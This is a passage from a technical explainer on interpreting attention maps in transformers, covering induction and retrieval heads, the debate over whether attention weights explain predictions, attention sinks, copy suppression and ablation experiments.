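At each colon, where the model has to predict the label, the head attends mostly to earlier lines of the same type. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different label. On a range of similar problems, about 65 percent of its attention from the colons went to correct positions. The lines came from four templates at random, so attention spread evenly over the labels would put only about a quarter on correct positions.

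This matching by category is a form of fuzzy induction. Olsson and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the same heads also copy literally. Literal copying may be a special case of the fuzzy rule, as translating English into English would be a special case of translation. Or a head may copy literally when it reads the tokens directly and match by meaning when it reads the information earlier layers have added to them.

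The paper calls these examples anecdotal, and its map for the third head shows attention only from the colons because the other rows were removed. The 65 percent figure is stronger evidence than the map because it comes from many problems. But it measures attention, and the model might still get the labels right without this head.

### The final colon in Llama-3-8B

Crosbie and Shutova examined the final token's attention in the same kind of task. They gave Llama-3-8B pairs of words with arbitrary labels, such as "grape shark: Foo" for a fruit and an animal, and "couch soldier: Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. The prompt ended with a new pair and a colon. They left out any example that shared a word with the new pair in the same role, so the model could not find the answer by matching a word.

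In the head with the highest prefix-matching score, the final colon attended mainly to earlier labels, and most of all to "Foo", the right answer. Ordinary induction explains the attention to labels in general, because every label in the prompt follows a colon. But a head that simply attended to the tokens after earlier colons would attend to all the labels equally, so the preference for "Foo" requires information about the categories.

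Another map shows that this information was available to the head before the colon. From "ape", the second half of "grape", the same head attended to the animals that had followed other fruits. Crosbie and Shutova saw this behaviour in several heads and for other categories. The preference for the right label at the final colon was less regular, and they describe it as "not universally consistent" and clearest in later layers.

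Attention to earlier tokens is harder to interpret in a later layer. By then, other heads may have computed the category, or even the answer, and written it at the colon's position. The head's stronger attention to "Foo" could then result from the model's choice instead of causing it. Crosbie and Shutova then removed such heads and measured how much performance fell, which is a separate kind of evidence.

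### The next token or the end of the next word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that when the next word consists of several tokens, some of the heads that copy it attend to its first token and others to its last. Llama-2-7b, for instance, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When a phrase ending in "the windowpane" is repeated and the model reaches the second "the", some heads attend from there to "window" and others to "ane".

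Feucht and colleagues call the first kind token induction heads and the second kind concept induction heads. To explain the second kind, they propose that a model gathers a word's meaning at the word's last token, since only that position has access to all the pieces. A head that attends to "ane" could therefore retrieve the whole word.

They identified these heads by activation patching rather than by looking at attention maps. They gave the model some random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then a new line and the same random tokens again, so that the name should come next. In a second prompt, they replaced everything before the new line with other random tokens, so the model could not predict the name. They then took one head's output at the last random token of the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second.

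If this raises the probability of the name's second token, the head must have carried more than the next token. The average increase is the head's concept copying score. For the token copying score, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the increase in the first one's probability. As a check, they measured how much each head raised the probability of the second random token. The largest of these increases were at least three times smaller than those for names, so concept heads seem to carry meaningful units and not just whatever token comes next.

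Only then did they compare the heads' attention. For the last random token, which they write $x'_n$, they averaged

$$A[x'_n, r_1] \quad\text{and}\quad A[x'_n, c_m]$$

where $r_1$ is the first of the random tokens due next and $c_m$ is the last token of the name. The first average is the familiar prefix-matching score. Across the heads of Llama-2-7b, it correlated with the token copying score at 0.63, and the second average correlated with the concept copying score at 0.44. The correlations were significant in all four models they tested. So the maps give a fair indication of what a head carries, but far from a complete one. Some heads attended to both places.

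The weights *A* in these formulas are not raw attention weights. Feucht and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescale the row to sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_{m \le i} a_{im}\,\lVert v_m\rVert}$$

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the start token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on "ane", whose value vector has length 2. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length gives 0.08 and 0.4, which rescale to adjusted weights of 0.17 and 0.83. The raw map would show little attention to "ane", even though the head was copying it. The adjustment mostly removes attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the head's output.

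### Retrieval heads

Induction depends on a token that repeats an earlier one or resembles it. A question about one sentence in a long document may give the model less to match. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for the heads that retrieve such a sentence. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it.

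Their method watches the final row of each map while the model writes its answer. A head copies a token if, at the moment the model produces that token, the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. If *a* is the set of answer tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head *h* copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$R(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|}$$

A head that copies four out of ten answer tokens scores 0.4. Wu and colleagues found a small number of high-scoring heads in every model that could reproduce the needle. The models came from four families (LLaMA, Yi, Qwen and Mistral) and included base and chat versions. The same heads stayed in use after further training for longer texts or for chat. When these heads were not active, the models failed to find the needle and gave made-up answers.

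The retrieval score doesn't cleanly separate retrieval from induction. Once the model has written the first word of the needle, an ordinary induction head can find that word in the document and copy the words that follow. It would then score highly on every token except the first, even if a different head had located the needle.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that the score recognises only strict copy-and-paste, so it may miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases or reasons over a passage. This matters for two-hop questions. In the Russ prompt, a head that attends from the final token to "Showing" as the model answers "Showing" would score 1, but a head that retrieved "Hay" for the first hop would score 0 because "Hay" is not part of the answer, even if the model relied on it.

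### Reading a rhyme head by its features

A head's attention map alone doesn't explain why the head attends where it does. HeadVis, a tool that Luger and colleagues built at Anthropic, shows a head's attention on many passages and can also break down the head's calculation into contributions from individual features.

Suppose the residual stream at position *i* is roughly a sum of feature directions $u_a$ with strengths $f_a(i)$. The attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

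$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, \frac{(u_a W_Q)\cdot(u_b W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. In this method, called QK attribution, the largest terms show which feature at the query position matched which feature at the key position. OV attribution shows what the head moves by pairing features at the key position with the features that the head's output promotes.

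In a poem, one of their heads attended from the "'m" of "I'm" to whatever had followed an earlier "I'm", as a standard induction head would. But its largest attention weight on the page was from "gleam", which had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

| | Literal induction head | Rhyme head |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at the looking token | The current token is X | An "ea" sound at the end of a line |
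| Feature at the looked-at token | This token came after X | A line break after an "ee" sound |
| Feature the head moves | The current token is Y | The current token is a line break |
| Feature the head promotes | Say Y | Say a line break |

The fuzzy matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit copies just as it does in a literal induction head. In this example, the head predicts that the line ends after "gleam". The attention map alone could suggest that the head chooses the rhyme, but "gleam" is already in the text when the head acts.

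Luger and colleagues found other fuzzy induction heads that match opposites, relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, and the first items of two separate lists. In each case, the final token may look back at a word that comes after one spelled nothing like the final token.

Attribution is also limited because it explains the score for one pair of positions at a time, while the attention weight depends on the scores of all the other positions too. A head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if not, by scoring the first kind higher. Luger and colleagues point out that their analysis would not detect such a rule.

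### Heads that look simpler on a narrow task

Researchers often find a head while studying one task and name it after that task. HeadVis lets them check whether the name fits what the head does on text in general, and Luger and colleagues found that it rarely does.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier identified a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, the same head also attends from the second token of a year to the first, as in "776" to "1", and between the pieces of long words, as in "ability" to "interpret".

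A single operation inside the head might still produce all three patterns on the attention map. To check, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers were therefore fairly confident that the head has three unrelated functions, although they treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not proof.

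For the simplest of the jobs, the maps and the attributions both suggested that the head links the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999, since the tokenizer splits all of those years in the same way. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Examples chosen from ordinary text had not revealed this limit.

Another head from earlier work appeared to answer multiple-choice questions. It attended from the point where the model gives its answer to the correct option, and copied that option's label. But none of the passages where it attended most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. This time the plots showed one continuous cloud, and the maps only vaguely indicated the head's role.

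QK attribution helped more. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, the head matched a signal for "about to produce content of this kind" at the looking position with one for "this is the relevant content" at the looked-at position, then copied what it found there. The features differed across the three cases and were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped the "relevant content" features close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

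If they are right, a bright cell between the final token and the correct answer can appear late in the process, because the head attends to content that other parts of the model have already marked as relevant. The head's map then shows where the model retrieves the answer from, but not the earlier computation that selected it.

### What a map can suggest

Attention maps are most useful for generating hypotheses to test. One came from the head in the Zambia example, which attended from "Ivory" to "a". The tokens it attended from and to most strongly, on average, were mostly places, with some names of people and teams. In one passage, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known as a Net. This suggested the opposite of the obvious link between a team and its players.

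Luger and colleagues tested this on their own sentences. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. They then generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities belong to one country when one of them does not. In 98 percent of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The weights supported the same interpretation. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head turned them into queries and keys, the average fell to −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. So the head directs attention away from items in the same set.

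This also explained the bright cell under "a". To find the head that had written the Zambian information there, the researchers ranked all the other heads by their attention from "a" to the nonprofit's name. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, cut the attention to 0.10, about as much as replacing it with Zambia had. With the 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27, still well below the original 0.87, so a mismatch of countries accounts for only part of this cell's brightness. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit the rule either, and some had nothing to do with places.

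Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, find such hidden content without choosing examples by eye. Across two million tokens of web text, they record how much a head attends from each type of token to each other type, and what it moves on average. They use this to predict what the head would do if only the tokens mattered, not their order or what earlier layers had added to them. They then rank heads by how far their actual output differs from the prediction.

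They applied this to the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, because other researchers have catalogued that model well enough to check the results. Three induction heads, with induction scores of 0.90 to 0.93, ranked in the top twenty, along with several heads that copy names. Previous-token heads ranked near the bottom, because their attention always goes one step back, which is easy to predict from average word pairs.

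They also split each departure into unusual attention and unusual content. For one of the induction heads, the two parts were 0.17 and 0.11, so unusual attention accounted for more of the departure. For a head in the tenth of the twelve layers, the figures were 0.11 and 0.20. This head had an induction score of only 0.02, and no earlier study had described it. Adler and colleagues decoded what it moved in the eight cases with the largest departures, and each time they got the topic of the document. The head's attention map would not show this. Eight cases are few, and the researchers do not claim that their description is complete. Three of the top twenty heads remain unexplained, even though the model is one of the most thoroughly studied language models.

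In the Russ prompt, a bright cell under "Showing" could come from a retrieval head, a head that attends to any city name, or a head that copies whatever earlier layers have marked as the answer. With ten more couples in the prompt, the second kind would be easy to spot on the map because it would spread its attention over all the cities, but the other two would still look the same as each other.

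## Evidence on attention weights: when a bright cell is not an influence

A large weight in an attention map doesn't necessarily mean a large influence on the output, although people who read these maps usually assume it does. Researchers debated this assumption in 2019, using models quite different from today's, and neither side clearly won. Their tests are still useful, and later work on transformers has found several ways in which a bright cell can mislead.

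### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word, here in both directions, and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Each text therefore has only one row of attention weights. Other researchers had often presented such rows as evidence of which words were responsible for the prediction.

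Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights showed how much each word influences the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and with how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70 percent of word pairs in the same order.

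The average correlation between attention and the gradient measure was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. Replacing the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately raised the figure for film reviews to about 0.65. On a task that required combining two supporting facts, as the Russ question does, the correlation was 0.17 with the recurrent network and 0.84 with the simpler one. However, the recurrent network got only 48 percent of these questions right, so this is weak evidence about how a model successfully combines two facts.

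Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to change the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, leaving the word vectors alone, and often found that the prediction changed little. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was". The model's output was 0.01 with both sets of weights, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

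Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network had already mixed the words together. If "waste of time" has affected the vectors of all the nearby words, the final layer might score three of them at −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any weighted average of these scores lies between −4.7 and −4.5, which gives an output of about 0.01. This account also fits the exceptions. When the task was to detect diabetes from hospital notes, shuffling the weights often changed a positive prediction, probably because a few words determined it.

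### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but not the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights using parts trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parts and chose new weights for each text separately. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only possible one.

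Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to retrain the model with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, arguing that attention can't explain predictions that don't need it. They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights for those patients are less impressive.

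In another test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. Finally, they trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. Its training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

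where the first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and *λ* sets the balance. These are the F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Original model | Equal weights | Simple model with original weights | Simple model with adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
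| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences about films | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversarial weights mostly worked poorly. On film reviews, the model did worse with them than with equal weights, which gave it a score of 0.863. So the original weights contain information about which words matter.

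But the second model also succeeded at its own task. On film reviews it scored 0.906 with clearly different attention weights, although the difference was less extreme than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. A claim that the final token attended to "Hay" and that the model used it to find the city is meant to be a faithful explanation, and both papers advise caution about such claims.

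### From recurrent networks to transformers

These results don't transfer directly to language models. A large transformer has hundreds or thousands of heads, most of which act many layers before the output. In a recurrent network that reads in both directions, any word's vector may contain information about later words, which can't happen in a language model.

Later theoretical work studied a model somewhat closer to a transformer. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a classifier with a single layer of several attention heads. They derived exact formulas for its gradients and for LIME, a method that deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output. They found both more informative than the attention weights, partly because attention weights are never negative and so can't show whether a word counted for or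 against the prediction. In their example review, every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed that it counted against the prediction. Average attention ranked "popular" highest, but LIME and the gradient methods did not.

Lopardo and colleagues also describe work by Wen and colleagues (2024) on transformers that learn to process nested brackets. One layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while the model remained highly accurate.

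Attention weights can even encode the answer. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, trained a classifier that could attend only to the first five words of a film review and to four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which they added to every review. In the version that summed the weighted vectors, the model put 68 percent of its attention on "A" for positive reviews and 93 percent on the other three for negative ones. The final layers could therefore distinguish positive from negative reviews by which token received the attention. Here the weights strongly affect the output, but the attended tokens carry no information about the review. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model exploited a small difference between the tokens' vectors, since the one for "A" was slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

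*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the position making the prediction gave the word's mention in the instruction an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads, so they could mask one or two that determined the outcome, but they show that total attention to an instruction is a poor guide to whether the model will follow it.

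### A large weight on a short vector

As in the "windowpane" example, a head can put most of its weight on the start token and still fetch most of its information elsewhere. If a head in the Russ prompt gives 0.80 to the start token, whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.15 to "Hay", whose vector has length 2, the products of weight and length are 0.08 and 0.30. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting this product in place of the weight:

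$$\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the vector from position *j* after passing through the head's value and output matrices, and $b_V$ is a constant vector that some models add. Feucht and colleagues used the length of the value vector alone in their adjusted weights. Kobayashi and colleagues' version is closer to what reaches the residual stream, because the output matrix can change the vector's length.

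They tested it on BERT, an older transformer whose positions can attend in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives a lot of attention to "[SEP]", a token that separates two passages, but that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. This is because larger weights on "[SEP]" tended to fall on shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the product of weight and vector length stayed small, and so did the token's contribution. For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

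BERT also reduces the influence of common words in a way that the attention weights don't show. The rarer a word was, the longer its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so an attention map would make it look as if BERT treats common and rare words much alike.

A value-weighted map multiplies each attention weight by the length of its value vector, so a large weight on a short vector no longer looks like a strong influence. It is almost as easy to make as an ordinary map, but it doesn't show the direction of the vectors. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out when the head adds them, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later part of the model uses.

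### Attention sinks

The start token in this example is an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token, where many models place a special start token, often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a 15-billion-parameter model gave the first token 46.7 percent of its attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer.

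Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold *ε*:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{(h)}_{i1} > \varepsilon\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of heads in the model, *T* is the length of the text, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, the rate rises with the size of the model:

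| Model | Heads | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

In the largest model, then, more than three quarters of the maps are mostly one bright column at the left edge.

The simplest explanation is that a head must attend to something. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

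Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks stop a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every time a head attends to a word, it spreads information from that word, and after enough layers the vectors at different positions could become hard to tell apart. They changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much more when they removed the start token. As further evidence, they trained small models on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks in models trained on 128-token texts but many in those trained on longer ones.

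A sink contributes little information, but removing it can ruin a model's predictions because the heads' attention weight then goes to other tokens. Barbero and colleagues trained a model of about 120 million parameters with the start token always in first place. When they removed that token at test time, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. When they trained a model without a special start token, a sink formed at whichever token came first.

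Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a model can recognise its sink. In Llama and Qwen models, one or two early steps add enormous values to a few entries of the vector at certain tokens, usually including the first. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. Here are two invented vectors with four entries, rescaled to length 2:

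| Before | After |
|---|---|
| (1000, 1, −2, 1) | (2.000, 0.002, −0.004, 0.002) |
| (1000, −1, 3, 0.5) | (2.000, −0.002, 0.006, 0.001) |

The huge entry dominates the token's vector, so the attention layer receives nearly the same input whatever the word is. The token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and heads can learn to match it by default.

Barbero and colleagues consider sinks necessary for working well with long texts, but Sun and colleagues could suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text. Both could be right if a model with a different design can limit mixing in another way. Existing models would still depend on the sinks they learned during training.

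Some sinks may contribute to the output. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent evidence that the sink in such models carries information about the whole input and affects the output. Using a value-weighted map is therefore safer than assuming that the first token contributes nothing.

A common remedy is to leave the first column out of the plot and rescale the others. In the earlier example, this raises the weight on "Hay" from 0.15 to 0.75, because the start token held 0.80. But if a head gave the start token 0.99 and "Hay" 0.0075, rescaling would also show 0.75 for "Hay", even though the head was practically switched off. Readers therefore need to know how much weight the hidden column held. Masking the first token inside the model is a different operation and can break the model, as the loss of 7.56 shows.

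### Attention that lowers a token's probability

A head can also attend strongly to a word and make it less likely to come next. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this is the main role of a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love". The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

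Suppose the logits before the head acts are 5 for "love" and 4 for "war". With only these two options, "love" would have a probability of 0.73. If the head lowers the logit for "love" by 2, that probability falls to 0.27 and "war" becomes more likely. On the attention map, a bright cell under "love" looks just like the cell that a copying head would produce.

McDougall and colleagues confirmed both parts of the mechanism in the weights. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96 percent, a query that represents a prediction of the token matches that token more strongly than any other. So the head attends to the token the model is about to predict, if the prompt already contains it.

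To see how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they kept only copy suppression, replaced the rest of the head's output with its average, and compared the result with replacing all of it:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{replaced}}} = 0.769$$

Each *D* measures how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, averaged over a large sample of web text. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for about 77 percent of the head's effect. The researchers do not explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

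A copy suppression head could be mistaken for an induction head. McDougall and colleagues think that copy suppression explains some heads that Olsson and colleagues had called anti-induction heads. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, induction heads predict the token that followed last time, and a copy suppression head in a later layer would attend to that same token. Its attention map would show the same shifted diagonal, and it could get a high prefix-matching score while working against the copying. Crosbie and Shutova identify induction heads by prefix matching alone, so they could have included copy suppression heads.

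The check is to calculate the head's direct effect on the output. For a looked-at position *j* and a candidate next token *t*, this is

$$a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}\, w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the column of the unembedding for *t*. Leaving aside the final rescaling, a positive number means that the head raises the token's logit and a negative number that it lowers it. This works well for the GPT-2 head, because most of its effect reaches the output directly. It works less well for heads in early layers, whose output many later layers may transform.

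In the Russ prompt, an induction head might wrongly promote "Hay", and a later head might then attend from the final token to "Hay" to suppress it. This attention would appear as a bright cell and would help the model predict "Showing", but it would not retrieve the bridge entity.

Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. If a researcher removes the head that copies a word, the suppression head has nothing left to suppress, so the output changes less than expected. McDougall and colleagues found that this effect accounts for 39 percent of GPT-2 Small's compensation for removed heads in a task where the model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

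### A position that holds other words

A column's label can misname what a head reads there, as the word "a" in the text about Zambia showed. Jain and Wallace suspected the same kind of mixing in recurrent networks. In a transformer it is part of normal working, and it adds up over layers. Barbero and colleagues give an upper limit on how sensitive the final position *n* can be to a small change in an earlier token *j*:

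$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_n^{L}}{\partial x_j^{0}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{routes } j \to n} \bar{a}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{a}^{(2)}\, \bar{a}^{(1)}$$

A route is a path from *j* to *n* that either stays in place or moves to a later position at each layer. Each factor $\bar{a}$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the layer's heads, plus an extra amount if the step stays in place. *C* limits how much a single layer can magnify a change. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, even though changing a word may change them too.

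A simple example is a hypothetical model with two layers and one head in each. In the first layer, "spouse" attends to "Russ" with a weight of 0.8. In the second, the final token attends to "spouse" with a weight of 0.9 and to "Russ" with a weight of 0.02. The weights along the route through "spouse" multiply to 0.72, but the final token's row in the second map is nearly blank under "Russ". If the first head copied the name, most of the information about Russ that reaches the final token comes through the column labelled "spouse".

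The labels' reliability also changes during training. Adler and colleagues replaced the heads of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with their average behaviour for each type of token. Early in training this made almost no difference to the models' predictions, so the heads' effect on predictions depended mostly on the tokens' identities. The difference began to grow around the time induction appeared, as the vectors came to depend more on context.

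To find out what a head reads at a position, researchers trace which heads in earlier layers wrote there. They look up that position's row in those heads' attention maps, preferably value-weighted ones, and repeat the process for any important tokens they find. They can then change one of those tokens in the prompt and see whether the cell in the later head's map changes. The work grows quickly because Llama-3-8B, for example, has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair could pass information through many positions. Attention maps also don't show what the feed-forward layers in between do to that information.

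## Evidence from training and removal: how much rests on induction heads

Researchers can test whether a model's predictions depend on a head by removing the head from a trained model, or by changing the training so that such heads form sooner, later or not at all.

Most of these experiments measure in-context learning, the use of information from the prompt without changing the model's weights. Researchers use the term for two measurements. One is how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. The other is few-shot performance, a model's accuracy on a task after it has seen a few solved examples in the prompt. The evidence that in-context learning depends on induction heads is much stronger for the first measurement than for the second.

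### Removing a head or blocking its attention

Ablation means removing a head's contribution while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many other texts.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters because a head may add much the same vector whatever the prompt. Suppose a head adds 5 in some direction on average and 7 on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes all 7, while mean ablation removes only the 2 specific to this prompt. Later layers were trained with values near 5, so zero ablation could disrupt them even if the head always added exactly 5 and carried no information about the prompt.

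Attention knockout leaves the head in place and blocks its attention between chosen positions. The researcher sets the score for a pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax:

$$s_{ij} = -\infty \;\Rightarrow\; a_{ij} = 0$$

The head's other weights then grow until they sum to 1. In the worked row for "Russ is married to", blocking "Russ" raises the weight on "is" from 0.11 to 0.58, and the weights on "married" and "to" from 0.04 to 0.21 each. The head still adds information at the final token, but most of it now comes from a word that normally gets little weight, which can itself harm the prediction.

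If ablating a head changes the model's answer, the answer depended on that head, though perhaps not on the bright cell in its attention map. A knockout can test a single cell, such as the final token's attention to "Hay". Neither method can show that a head is enough to produce the answer by itself. If the answer stays the same, the head may still have been supplying it, because other heads can compensate.

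### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured how much each one gained from context:

$$G = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ is the average loss on the 50th token of a text and $L_{500}$ the average loss on the 500th. Early in training, the gain was below 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

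Induction heads formed in the same window. The event left a visible bump in a loss curve that otherwise flattened smoothly. One-layer models showed no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little from context. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

The models' individual predictions also changed as one would expect if induction heads had just appeared. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would copy "Dursley", the word that had followed "Mrs" both times before.

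This evidence is still correlational. The researchers ruled out some other causes, since no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window and small models trained only on books went through the same change. But they trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. They also saved the largest models only 14 or 15 times, at doubling intervals, so the change in those models can be dated only roughly. Their main worry is that other heads that build on an earlier head's output may form in the same window. A large model has room for many of these, and together they could account for more of the gain than induction heads do.

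The gain is an odd measure because it was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models do predict better, but they get most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the formula leaves out. A similar gain across models can't show that the same heads are responsible at every size, or that they remain responsible until the end of training.

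### Making induction easier to learn

A better test is to change when induction heads can form and see whether the gain moves too. Olsson and colleagues did this by altering the keys. In each head, they mixed the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the number *α* for each head, and *σ* maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In the sequence "Russ Hay … Russ", the key at "Hay" can now contain the key for "Russ". The second "Russ" can therefore attend to "Hay" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough.

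With these changed keys, one-layer models developed the gain from context that they ordinarily lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token produces the gain in small models. It's slightly weaker evidence for induction heads in particular, because the new keys make it easier to build any head that depends on the preceding token.

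Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, kept the standard architecture and changed the training data. First they had to find out which training samples help an induction head to form. For this they used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one sample counted for more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

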